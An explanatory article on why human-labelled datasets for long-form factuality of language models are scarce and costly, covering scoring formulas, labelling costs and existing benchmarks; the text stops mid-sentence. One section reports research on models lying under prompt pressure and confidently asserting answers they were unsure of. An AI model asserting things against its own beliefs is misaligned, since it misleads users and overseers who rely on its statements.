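# The scarcity of human-labelled datasets for long-form factuality, and what it means for claims that language models are truthful

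## What a human factuality label is and what it is used for

Large language models often answer in a paragraph or more of text, and these long-form answers make many separate factual statements, some right and some wrong. Researchers measure long-form factuality by counting how many of those statements are correct. They split the answer into claims, each a single checkable piece of information (some papers write "atomic fact"). They then compare every claim with an evidence source, such as Wikipedia or a page of web search results, and give it a verdict. A human label is a verdict given by a person. An automated judge is a model or pipeline that does the splitting and labelling in a person's place. Most published comparisons of language models' truthfulness rely on automated judges, and the main reason to trust those judges is that they agree with a small set of human labels.

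The claim became the usual unit of labelling because a larger unit can mix supported and unsupported information, and then no single verdict fits it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found this mix in 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in short biographies.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model for a short biography of Orla Venning, a person invented for this example, and the model writes: "Orla Venning was a Danish botanist, born in Aarhus in 1871. She catalogued the mosses of Iceland, published the catalogue in 1912 and kept bees in later life." The evidence source is an encyclopedia with an entry on her. A labeller's sheet could look like this.

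| Claim | Encyclopedia entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Venning was a Danish botanist | agrees | supported |
| 2. Her birthplace was Aarhus | agrees | supported |
| 3. Her birth year was 1871 | has 1874 | not supported |
| 4. She catalogued the mosses of Iceland | agrees | supported |
| 5. The catalogue came out in 1912 | agrees | supported |
| 6. She kept bees in later life | has nothing on this | not supported |

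Factual precision is P = S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Here it is 4/6, or 67%. FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, is the average of P over the prompts that a model answers. Every claim has the same weight, so the wrong birth year lowers precision as much as a wrong profession would. The result also depends on how the labeller divides the text into claims. If "Danish" and "a botanist" are counted as two claims, the same text has S = 5, T = 7 and a precision of 71%.

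Precision does not account for omissions. The one-line answer "Orla Venning was a Danish botanist" has a precision of 100%. Min and colleagues noted this problem themselves, citing a generated biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Factual recall is the share of the required facts that an answer includes. Open questions seldom come with a list of those facts, so many evaluators treat K supported claims as a complete answer and set R = min(1, S/K). F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), or zero if no claim is supported. At K = 5, the Venning biography has an R of 4/5 and an F1@5 of 0.73, while the one-line answer has an F1@5 of 0.33.

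The score depends heavily on K. As long as S does not exceed K, the formula reduces to 2S/(T + K), so raising K from 5 to 10 lowers the Venning biography's score from 0.73 to 0.50 with the same labels. Under this formula, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported exceeds S/(T + K), half the current score. For the Venning biography at K = 5 that threshold is 36%, so a model trained to maximise F1@5 would gain by adding a guess that is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

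Researchers set K in different ways. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, took F1@K from SAFE, an earlier automated judge, and set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs the same kind of judge on GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims. Under either rule, a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the comparison. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that nobody can infer how many facts a good answer needs from the way models behave. They retrieve documents on the question, extract a reference list of facts and count how many of them the answer covers. If the encyclopedia entry on Venning held ten facts and the biography covered four, recall would be 40%. A weakness of this method is that a language model extracts the facts and another automated step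 decides which ones the answer covers.

A claim can also be supported but irrelevant. If "Denmark is a country in Europe" were added to the biography and the labeller accepted it as supported, precision would rise to 71% and F1@5 to 0.83. The human labellers in the study by Min and colleagues had a separate label for irrelevant claims, which counted against the answer. Automated judging commonly counts them in the answer's favour. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, filtered irrelevant claims out of the long answers of models trained for factuality, and precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points.

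### Three senses of "truthful"

A "truthful" statement may be one that is true, one that a chosen evidence source supports, or one that matches what the speaker believes. A statement can easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose the title page of Venning's catalogue carries the date 1911, so that the encyclopedia is wrong, and letters in a family archive show that she did keep bees. Claim 5 is then false although the encyclopedia supports it, and claim 6 is true although the encyclopedia does not support it. The share of true claims is also 4/6, but the four true claims include claim 6 instead of claim 5.

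A factuality label records whether a source supports a statement. Min and colleagues chose to measure support because they think the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source that end users trust, and because a labeller can at least determine whether Wikipedia contains a fact. Readers of the scores mostly want to know whether the statements are true, so for them support is a proxy for truth.

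A "supported" label is a better guide to truth than an "unsupported" label is to falsehood, because "unsupported" often means only that the labeller found no evidence. In Song and colleagues' human study, annotators checked 320 claims against Google Search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Song and colleagues then grouped the contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. Precision on these claims was therefore 55%, but the annotators found contrary evidence for fewer than 3%, so the other 45% cannot all be counted as false. Using a wider evidence source can change the labels even when the text stays the same. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that FActScore's automated judge marks some supported facts as unsupported. Its own judge uses Google Search to recheck every claim that fails a first check. If a search turned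 up an old newspaper piece on Venning's beehives, the precision of her biography would rise from 67% to 83%.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently under neutral questioning. It calls a model accurate when that belief matches the facts, and it counts a lie when the model, under pressure from the prompt, asserts something that differs from the belief. If the model behind the Venning biography gives 1874 whenever someone asks it plainly, then "1871" differed from its belief; if it always gives 1871, it made an honest mistake. Claim 3 is labelled "not supported" in both cases, so the label doesn't show what the model believed.

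The distinction matters in practice because accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). They complain that developers often present truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has separate entries for factual hallucinations and for MASK. According to its summary, Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates slightly more, which can happen when a model attempts more questions and so gets more right and more wrong. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A factuality label on such an answer would show only whether the evidence source supported it.

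### What researchers do with the labels

The simplest use of human labels is to score a model directly. Min and colleagues paid people to check biographies written by three systems of the time against Wikipedia. The resulting scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These scores are averages of the human verdicts. But each label applies only to one claim in one text, so the existing labels don't apply to the new text a newer model writes.

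That is why labels are more often used to validate an automated judge. The researcher runs the judge on answers that people have already labelled and compares the verdicts. If they match well enough, the researcher applies the judge to unlabelled answers. Min and colleagues validated their judge on labelled output from three systems, then applied it to 6,500 unlabelled biographies. Song and colleagues used their 320 labelled claims to choose among four language models for the verification step, and picked GPT-4o because it agreed best with the annotators.

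Researchers can also use labels to test methods for detecting or reducing errors. A detector flags doubtful claims in an existing answer, so researchers can count its hits and misses against the labels on that answer. Min and colleagues ran this test on a detector that consults no evidence source. A training procedure meant to reduce errors produces a different model with different answers, so its developers must either pay for new labels or, as they usually do, use an automated judge. Amatya and colleagues re-ran five such procedures, all with published gains in factuality, and found that none of the gains reproduced in full. Their long-form comparison also relies on an automated judge, so it does not show how human labellers would have judged the answers.

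### From a public claim down to the labels

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5, lets a reader trace most of the steps behind a claim of this sort. OpenAI publicly claims that gpt-5-thinking has a hallucination rate 65% smaller than that of its predecessor, o3, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The hallucination rate is the percentage of claims with a minor or major error, roughly 1 − P. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the rates behind the 65% figure, 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3. Per answer, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims and o3 made 7.7, so shorter answers explain little of the difference.

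An automated judge, a language model with web access, produced both rates by extracting the claims and looking for errors in them. People then independently labelled claims that the judge had extracted, and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

A 25% disagreement rate is large when the rates being compared are 4.5% and 12.7%. The ranking of the two models could still be right if the judge errs about equally on both, but the card doesn't break down agreement by model. OpenAI may also be right about the disagreements, in which case the human labels were less reliable than the judge, and the 75% agreement rate is a poor guide to how accurate the judge is.

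A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that model's August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reduces factual error rates by roughly 60% relative to GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. An automated judge with web access again identified the errors, but the section on hallucinations gives no figure for how often the judge agrees with people. Readers therefore have to assume that a check like the one for GPT-5 still holds for newer models and other prompts.

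### Prompt sets and labelled datasets

Papers use "benchmark" for both labelled datasets, which contain model answers with human labels on their content, and prompt sets, which contain only questions. LongFact, which many evaluations of long answers use, is a prompt set. It contains 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, written by GPT-4, and no labelled answers. Song and colleagues describe it the same way.

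The name FActScore is more confusing because it refers to a measure, a list of people to ask about and a collection of labelled biographies. Jafari and colleagues introduce it as a "human-annotated benchmark" but use only the names of 183 people from it, and none of the human labels from 2023. Six newer models write new biographies of those people, and a language model labels the claims.

OpenAI did much the same for GPT-5. It took prompts from LongFact and FActScore, then used o3 to list the claims in each answer and fact-check them in batches of ten. The error rates in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* are 0.7 to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 4.5 to 5.7% for o3. This means o3 graded its own answers as well as gpt-5-thinking's. The card calls this an evaluation on "two public factuality benchmarks", so a reader could easily suppose that the benchmarks came with human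 labels. The human check OpenAI reports was of the judge it used on ChatGPT conversations.

A prompt set alone has no human labels that can show the judge is wrong, so the scores depend on the evaluator's choices. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, the value of K or the judge moved the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

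## How a long answer is labelled and why the labels cost so much

In the 2023 study that introduced FActScore, Min and colleagues describe each step of human labelling and give a price. They studied a narrow case, short biographies checked against Wikipedia, which kept the cost down.

### From 183 names to labelled claims

Min and colleagues chose people from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, who also had a Wikipedia page. They sorted them into 20 categories, combining five levels of fame with four regions of the world, and drew 183 names evenly across the categories. They measured fame by the number of times a person occurs in Wikipedia or the number of views of the person's page, whichever was higher. The even draw includes many obscure people, which affects the result because ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least famous.

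Next they sent each of the three models the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name, and kept the answers unedited. They filtered out refusals with a set of rules. InstructGPT answered almost every time, PerplexityAI 91% of the time and ChatGPT 86%, which left about 505 biographies.

InstructGPT, one of the models under test, then split each sentence into a draft list of claims, which people revised. They split drafted claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. The final lists averaged 26 claims per answer for InstructGPT, 35 for ChatGPT and 41 for PerplexityAI, and contained roughly 17,000 claims altogether.

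A second group of annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience, labelled the claims. If a claim clearly had nothing to do with the prompt, they marked it irrelevant without looking it up. Otherwise they checked it against the English Wikipedia and marked it supported or not supported. A claim could also be irrelevant because it depended on an earlier one that was not supported. In a biography of Ylona Garcia, the annotators found no support for the claim that she had appeared in a particular programme, so they marked the next claim, that the programme was a TV show, as irrelevant. Other irrelevant claims came from answers about the wrong person, such as one that described the actor William Estes when the prompt was about John Estes.

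The freelancers earned 15 to 25 dollars an hour and had to pass a two-hour qualification test. Each task contained three biographies of the same person, one from each model, because Min and colleagues found that this saved time overall. A tenth of the tasks went to two freelancers each, to measure agreement, and the rest went to one. Labelling cost 4 dollars an answer, or about 2,000 dollars for the whole set.

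### What a comparison of ten models would cost

At 4 dollars each, the 6,500 further biographies that Min and colleagues scored automatically would have cost 26,000 dollars to label by hand. Those biographies averaged about 34 claims, the same as the labelled ones, so it is reasonable to apply the same price to them. (The paper's conclusion puts the cost at 65,000 dollars, which would mean 10 dollars an answer and doesn't fit the price given elsewhere in the paper.)

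At the freelancers' rates, 4 dollars pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or 17 to 28 seconds for each of 34 claims. This pace is plausible because an annotator who has read up on one person can check about a hundred claims from three biographies in one sitting. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual dataset of labelled claims, reports that its annotators handled roughly 350 claims an hour, about 10 seconds each, when they only had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect".

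The cost of labelling a comparison is a product of six quantities:

C = P × M × n × (t/60) × a × w

P is the number of prompts, M the number of models, n the number of claims per answer, t the minutes one annotator spends on one claim, a the number of annotators per claim, and w the hourly rate. Doubling any of them doubles the cost.

A much slower and more thorough procedure gives a second set of values for t, a and w. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired three professional annotators to label 1,952 claims from 170 Japanese answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on social media. For each claim, every annotator read the question and the full answer, inspected up to ten preselected web pages, and recorded the page and passage that decided the label. Each annotator spent about three minutes on a claim,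 which makes about nine minutes per claim and 294 person-hours in total. The labelling cost 14,632 dollars, or 7.50 dollars per claim and 86 dollars per answer. The annotation company's charge was about 50 dollars per hour worked, which is not the same as the annotators' pay.

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare ten current models on 100 prompts. Min and colleagues counted an average of 61 claims in GPT-4's biographies, so 60 claims per answer is a reasonable estimate. The comparison would then have 1,000 answers and about 60,000 claims.

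| | At FActScore's pace and pay | At Niwa and colleagues' pace and price |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per claim for one annotator (t) | 0.4 | 3 |
| Annotators per claim (a) | 1 | 3 |
| Hourly rate in dollars (w) | 20 | 50 |
| Person-hours | 400 | 9,000 |
| Cost in dollars | 8,000 | 450,000 |

The second estimate is 56 times the first. Slower checking accounts for a factor of 7.5, the extra annotators for a factor of 3 and the hourly rate for a factor of 2.5. An evaluator can count on the lower figure only if one encyclopedia page covers most of the answer. Even then, the formula leaves out recruitment, qualification tests and the work of splitting answers into claims. Niwa and colleagues avoided the splitting work by having a language model do all of it. They also needed two more annotators to settle the 2 to 3% of claims that their rules for combining the three labels left undecided.

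### Research reports written by agents

Some AI agents now search the literature and write research reports, which take far longer to label than biographies. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that one report could contain hundreds of checkable claims and that a difficult one could take hours to check. They therefore labelled only a sample, favouring claims that were important or likely to be wrong. Their dataset, DeepFact-Bench, has 944 claims from 20 reports and took over 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes a claim.

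That figure is not directly comparable with FActScore's 17 to 28 seconds, because the 400 hours cover the work of both outside experts and in-house annotators, and include three rounds of audits as well as the first labelling. In the audits, the experts reviewed the verdicts of AI verifiers and changed a label if the verifier's evidence was better. On the 621 claims in the test set, the first labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time. If the same share holds for the whole dataset, a first label took about 17 minutes.

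The unit is also larger, since a claim in DeepFact-Bench is a whole sentence, which may contain several facts. ChatGPT's biographies had 4.4 facts per sentence, and if the reports are similar, the first labelling took about 4 minutes per fact. That is still around ten times as long as in FActScore, where most claims had a single annotator and the figure includes no later audits.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the evidence source. The annotators of biographies could usually rely on a person's Wikipedia page, whereas the experts had to search the research literature. Huang and colleagues also count a sentence as "supported" only if sources bear out every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. An expert who has found a supporting paper therefore still has to look for opposing ones.

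Pay averaged about 30 dollars an hour. If the in-house annotators' time is valued at the same rate, the dataset cost at least 12,000 dollars, or 13 dollars a sentence. Labelling every sentence would cost much more. At 17 minutes a sentence, the first labels alone would take an expert 85 hours for a report with 300 checkable sentences.

Huang and colleagues argue that the audits do not account for most of the work. The number of test claims that needed expert work fell from 621 in the first labelling to 361, 247 and 182 in the audits, and the last audit took under 6% of the experts' time. They describe the first labelling as one-time work that any benchmark of this quality requires. But that work covers only those 20 reports. If another agent answers the same research questions, experts have to label its reports from scratch.

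### Why a new model needs new labels

This is the main reason why human labels on long answers are scarce. For a short question such as "In which year was Orla Venning born?", by contrast, someone looks up the answer once, records 1874, and can then use it to grade any model, including future ones. The grading can still go wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, rate exact text matching as a bad judge of one model's answers to trivia questions, since a correct answer may differ in wording from the reference. But the reference answer remains valid, and the cost of producing it doesn't depend on the number of models.

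Labels on a long answer do not carry over in this way, because another model's biography of Venning will include different facts and make different mistakes. Even the same model may write a different biography the next time. This is why the cost formula includes M. In the example above, adding an eleventh model would cost between 800 and 45,000 dollars. A developer that wanted human labels for twenty experimental versions of one model, most of which would never be released, would pay that amount twenty times.

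Some labels can be reused. If a new biography repeats the claim that Venning was a Danish botanist, the evaluator can copy the old label, provided the evidence source has not changed. Someone still has to recognise that the two claims are the same. More importantly, the old labels do not cover the new claims, which is where any new errors will be.

A more promising approach is to collect human judgements about the question instead of the answer. People could write down the facts that a good answer should contain, much as Jafari and colleagues have a language model do. Like a reference answer, the list could be reused for any number of models. It would measure factual recall, but an evaluator would still need another way to check claims that are not on it.

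Researchers who study claims written by people can often take the verdicts from published fact-checking articles. Niwa and colleagues point out that claims in model answers have no existing verdicts, so their annotators had to check each one from scratch. Such labels also become outdated quickly. Their dataset came out in October 2026, but its answers come from models such as a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The labels can still be used to test newer models as fact-checkers, as Niwa and colleagues do with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, but they do not measure how truthful those models' own answers are.

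### Scarce experts, changing evidence and longer answers

Few people are qualified to label technical answers, and each is competent only in a narrow area. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues asked a PhD-level annotator who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models to check a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults documents before answering. Both subjects belong to language-model research, yet such mismatches often made annotators slower and less accurate. Time away from a subject had a similar effect, and faculty members were often less attuned to fine details than current PhD students. Huang and colleagues therefore recruited students and built the reports around research questions the students had proposed.

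A second opinion, the usual remedy for doubtful labels, is also hard to get in such fields. Second annotators with a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. At first, even specialists working alone correctly judged only 61% of hidden test claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

Labels can also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues classified 39 of their 85 questions (46%) as having answers that may change, including 21 whose answers could change within a year. One question asks whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. Each label in their dataset therefore has a date, and they expect the evidence and labels to need periodic updates if the dataset stays in use. Labels for biographies are less likely to go out of date, particularly when the subject died long ago, but Wikipedia editors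 do revise pages. Maintaining a labelled dataset is a recurring expense, and the formula above covers only the first round of labelling.

If each claim takes the same time to label, the cost of labelling an answer rises in proportion to the number of claims. The number of claims in a biography rose from about 27 with InstructGPT to 61 with GPT-4. If an answer with 34 claims costs 4 dollars to label, one with 61 would cost about 7 dollars. Length also depends heavily on the task. The Japanese answers in Niwa and colleagues' dataset averaged 11 claims, while research reports contain hundreds.

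High costs also affect what researchers ask annotators to check. Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files from their evidence because annotators would have taken too long to read documents of several dozen pages. Huang and colleagues, as noted, labelled only part of each report. These savings make a dataset affordable but limit what its labels can show. In Niwa and colleagues' dataset, for example, a fact documented only in a government PDF would have been labelled "not enough information".

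### How often researchers collect human labels

An automated judge avoids most of this expense. *MUCH* estimates that people would need about 100 hours to label its full dataset. It used two OpenAI models instead, for roughly 50 dollars in total, and kept human labels for a subset. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) introduces PsiloQA, a dataset that marks the false passages within answers, and puts the cost of its automated labelling at 535 dollars. It roughly estimates that the human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, an older dataset of the same kind, cost 3,000 dollars. The comparison is approximate because the two datasets differ in size and content.

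The saving is smaller for research reports, but still large. Huang and colleagues' automated verifier costs $1.16 per sentence with GPT-4.1, compared with about $13 for the experts. An automated judge can also score a new model within hours of its release, while a team that wants human labels has to recruit and test annotators first.

Surveys of published papers suggest that researchers have responded to the cost of human labels by using human evaluation less and language models as judges more. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The share that used a language model as a judge was below 1% before 2023 and reached 46% in 2025, when only 16% of papers reported checking the model judge against human evaluation. Yang and colleagues used language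 models to extract these data, and the models agreed with human readers on whether a paper included human evaluation for 90% of a sample of 110 papers.

These figures overstate how common human factuality labels are, because human evaluation in the survey includes ratings of fluency, coherence and other qualities that an annotator can judge without looking anything up. The survey also covers translation, summarisation and dialogue, where factual accuracy may not be the main concern. Yang and colleagues suspect that model judges are replacing human evaluation in some of these tasks, and human evaluation fell most steeply in question answering. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

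Ilia and Aziz reviewed a smaller group of papers that comes closer to factuality. These 67 papers, published from 2020 to 2026, test whether a model's confidence in a generated answer predicts its correctness. Every such test needs a verdict on the answer, whether it is short or long. Only six of the papers (9%) got that verdict from people. The other 61 used an automated judge, and 14 of those 61 compared its verdicts with human ones.

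## The human-labelled datasets that exist

Researchers usually validate an automated judge against labels that others have already collected, and they have few to choose from. The table describes four datasets in which people judged the content of long-form answers. The cost figures above come from three of them. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) built the fourth, FastFact-Bench, in *FaStfact* to compare their automated judge with older ones. Its claim count comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), who reuse the dataset in *ElementCheck*.

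| Dataset | Texts | Human labels | How people labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies (2023) | about 505 short biographies by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI | about 17,000 claims | Freelancers checked claims against the English Wikipedia |
| FastFact-Bench (2025) | 400 answers on material from five earlier benchmarks | 6,953 claims | Annotators corrected a judge's list of claims and gave each claim one of five labels |
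| DeepFact-Bench (2026) | 20 research reports by AI agents | 944 sentences | Specialists searched the research literature, then audited the verdicts of AI verifiers |
| Niwa and colleagues' dataset (2026) | 170 Japanese answers by eleven models | 1,952 claims | Three professionals judged each claim against up to ten web pages |

The four datasets together hold about 27,000 human labels. Nearly two-thirds are from FActScore and cover the output of three systems in use in early 2023.

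Min et al., Wan et al. and Huang et al. have all published their data. Lage and Ostermann (2025) write in *OpenFActScore* that a FActScore record holds the prompt, the model's full output and, for each sentence, a list of labelled claims. Researchers can therefore test a judge's claim extraction separately from its verdicts. DeepFact-Bench also includes the whole report and a written rationale for every verdict, so readers can see why the experts chose a label and can dispute it.

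The datasets label claims differently. FActScore's "not supported" covers both contradicted and unmentioned claims. FastFact-Bench has separate labels for "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough confidence", alongside "supported" and "irrelevant". A researcher can therefore merge FastFact-Bench's labels to resemble FActScore's, but can't tell from FActScore's labels which unsupported claims were false.

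FastFact-Bench may also favour Wan and colleagues' own judge over others when claim lists are compared, because its annotators started from the claims that this judge had extracted. Per answer, they left an average of 14.8 claims unchanged, revised 0.9, added 2.2 and removed 1.2, so about 83% of the claims in the final lists are exactly as the judge wrote them. The annotators may have kept claims that they would have worded or divided differently if they had started from scratch.

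DeepFact-Bench's test set has 621 sentences, including 120 with an error that Huang and colleagues planted to see whether annotators would catch it. The experts found 27% of the other 501 unsupported, but this is not the error rate of the model-written reports, because the sample was not random.

### Older datasets and unpublished labels

Later papers also often return to three older datasets, FELM, ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench. FELM (2023) includes mathematics and reasoning problems as well as factual questions. ExpertQA (2024) has labels on whole sentences, usually from one or two experts per example. Factcheck-Bench (2024) is useful for diagnosis because it treats each step of checking as a separate task, from deciding whether a sentence is worth checking to the final verdict. It is also very small, and *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts 94 prompts in it, against 847 in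 FELM. In two further datasets from 2024, FAVA and HaluQuestQA, people marked the faulty passages in a text instead of judging a list of claims.

Some of the most relevant human labels have not been published. For *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 25 annotators judged the output of six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. The annotators could correct the extracted claims before searching the web for evidence, and each sentence took about 12 minutes. With 100 sentences per model on each of four prompt collections (counting the hardest part of FACTORY separately), the total would be 2,400 sentences and 480 hours of work, more than DeepFact-Bench required. But the paper reports the verdicts only as precision percentages, and the dataset it introduces consists of prompts. Similarly, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives the rate at which humans agreed with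 its judge, but not the labelled claims. Part of the scarcity is therefore due to labels going unpublished. Developers sometimes pay for human verdicts on recent models, but other researchers cannot use them to test a new judge.

### Prompt sets

Prompt sets are larger and more varied than labelled datasets. FACTORY is the largest in the table below. Liu and colleagues compiled FactRBench to measure recall as well as precision. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced LongHalluQA in *MAD-Fact* because they found a severe lack of Chinese material. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMUT, which tests whether an answer is complete.

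| Prompt set | Prompts | Origin | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (2024) | 2,280 | GPT-4 wrote them on 38 topics | The list of topics |
| FactBench (2024) | 1,000 | Real conversations with language models, filtered automatically | No prompt-by-prompt check |
| FACTORY (2025) | 10,156 | Models wrote them, starting from Wikipedia titles | Each prompt, for clarity, safety and whether public sources can answer it |
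| FactRBench (2025) | 1,096 | 649 from FactBench, 447 from Reddit | The prompts taken from FactBench |
| LongHalluQA (2025) | 2,746 | A model expanded short Chinese questions | Each prompt, for factual errors and ambiguity |
| GAMUT (2026) | 1,813 | A model wrote questions about photographs | Each question, and the facts a complete answer needs |

The 39 people who revised FACTORY's questions would have needed about 850 hours in total if each prompt took about five minutes. That is about twice the expert time spent on DeepFact-Bench, but FACTORY's questions remain usable with new models.

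Checking the questions removes one source of misleading scores. Chen, Li and colleagues found a LongFact prompt about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed. They also found that 16% of FactBench's hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top", which usually invite an opinion. An annotator may find no evidence for an answer to such a question, even if the model knows the subject well.

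For FactRBench, Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims from answers to 14 prompts that are not in the dataset itself. The annotators judged whether an automated judge had extracted the claims properly, not whether the claims were true. For FactRBench's prompts from FactBench, four language models wrote answers and an automated judge decided which claims in those answers to keep as reference facts.

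Prompt counts can also overstate how much human-labelled data exists. Liu and colleagues list FActScore with 500 prompts, but its human-labelled biographies cover only 183 people. The larger number matches the set that Min and colleagues scored automatically, which has 500 biographies from each of 13 models, or 6,500 in total. An evaluator who uses "FActScore prompts" may therefore be using names that have no human labels.

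### How benchmarks share material

Several of the datasets reuse material from others. FastFact-Bench draws on FActScore's biographies, ExpertQA, Factcheck-Bench, LongFact and HelloBench, a benchmark for long text generation. Wang and colleagues then turned FastFact-Bench into FastFact-Sent, which has sentence-level labels. More than half of FactRBench's prompts come from FactBench. LLM-AggreFact, a 2024 collection for testing fact-checking models, pools eleven earlier datasets, including ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench.

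FastFact-Bench and FastFact-Sent use the same human verdicts, so a judge's results on the two are not independent. To make FastFact-Sent, Wang and colleagues matched each labelled claim to the sentence it came from, using a similarity measure to find candidates and GPT-5.1 to confirm that the sentence implied the claim. They discarded unreliable matches, which left 5,020 sentences from 380 answers. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.4% and 95.2% of them. That review supports the matching, but nobody repeated the original fact-checking. If an annotator mislabelled a claim in 2025, the mistake can affect a judge's score on both datasets.

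Benchmarks that share only questions are less closely related. *Embedding Trust* (Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner, 2026) took 182 names from FActScore's biographies and had three newer models write about them, much as Jafari and colleagues did. The people and their Wikipedia pages are the same, so a judge that struggles with thin or confusing pages will probably struggle again. Two such benchmarks can therefore repeat the same weakness, and agreement between them is less informative than agreement between benchmarks with unrelated questions.

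Two judges can also agree because they share an origin. Lage and Ostermann rebuilt FActScore's judge with openly available models and tuned their choices on the 2023 human labels. They then scored ten older models' biographies from the FActScore repository, and the scores correlated with the original judge's at above 0.99. Both judges use the same procedure and scored the same texts, which no person had labelled. Their scores also differ in level. GPT-4 gets 73.1 from one version of the original judge and 50.1 from the new one, and the near-perfect correlation does not show which figure, if either, is close to what people would have found.

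Reusing a dataset also carries the risk that newer models have already seen it. Liu and colleagues limited their Reddit questions to those posted after January 2024, because the training data of the models they tested ended before then. A judge built on a 2026 model may have been trained on labels that have been on the public web since 2023.

Much bigger collections exist, but models produced their labels. Bhardwaj and colleagues released about 65,450 scored answers, each with 25 to 60 claims, for a total of at least 1.6 million claims. GPT-4.1 Mini supplied the verdicts. *FactCorrector* (2026) introduces VELI5, which has 17,522 question-and-answer instances built from Reddit threads. An automated system corrected the most popular answers, and a language model wrote deliberately false ones for contrast. With *VeriFastScore* (2025), Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues released the synthetic data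 they used to train a fast judge. Collections like these can be good training material, but researchers can't use them to check whether automated verdicts match human ones, because they contain no human verdicts.

### What the labelled datasets leave out

The most obvious gap is the lack of human labels for answers by current models. FastFact-Bench appeared in October 2025, so it can't contain answers by any model released since. GAMUT's results include newer systems such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an automated judge graded their answers.

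There is little human-labelled data in languages other than English. Niwa and colleagues labelled Japanese answers, but these all concern misleading claims from social media. MUCH covers several languages but has human labels on only part of its data. LongHalluQA has Chinese questions but no labelled answers. Ning and colleagues argue that translating English datasets would not fill the gap, because those datasets often overlook people, events and expressions specific to Chinese culture.

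Long texts are rare as well. FActScore's biographies average 111 to 155 words, depending on the model, and the answers in FastFact-Sent average 465. Wang and colleagues also test their judge on two small scientific collections, AdjuvantBench and CatalystBench, whose texts average only 100 and 134 words. DeepFact-Bench is the only dataset in the first table whose texts contain hundreds of claims, but it has labels for an average of only 47 sentences per report. A researcher can use it to test a judge on individual sentences, but not to test whether the judge would give a whole report the right score.

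Much of the material still depends on Wikipedia, including some that annotators check against the wider web. FACTORY's questions start from Wikipedia titles, and all three sources used by Bhardwaj and colleagues take their reference documents from Wikipedia. DeepFact-Bench departs furthest from Wikipedia, with experts in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. None of the datasets in the first table is devoted to medicine or law, where a factual error in a long answer could do considerable harm.

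None of the four has labels for omitted facts either. An annotator who works through the claims in an answer has no reason to record what the answer leaves out. GAMUT comes closest, with a reusable list of required facts for each question. A language model drafts the list, and annotators verify it against web sources.

The list can handle questions with many acceptable answers. If a user asks which dishes contain a certain ingredient, GAMUT may require any two of seven dishes and give extra credit for more. Liu and colleagues removed such questions, since nobody can compile a complete set of facts for a prompt like "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?"

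GAMUT also penalises an error more than an omission. Fixed rules turn the list into separate checks, and a language model decides whether the answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each one. With M, P, S and C as the numbers of checks in those four groups, the score is

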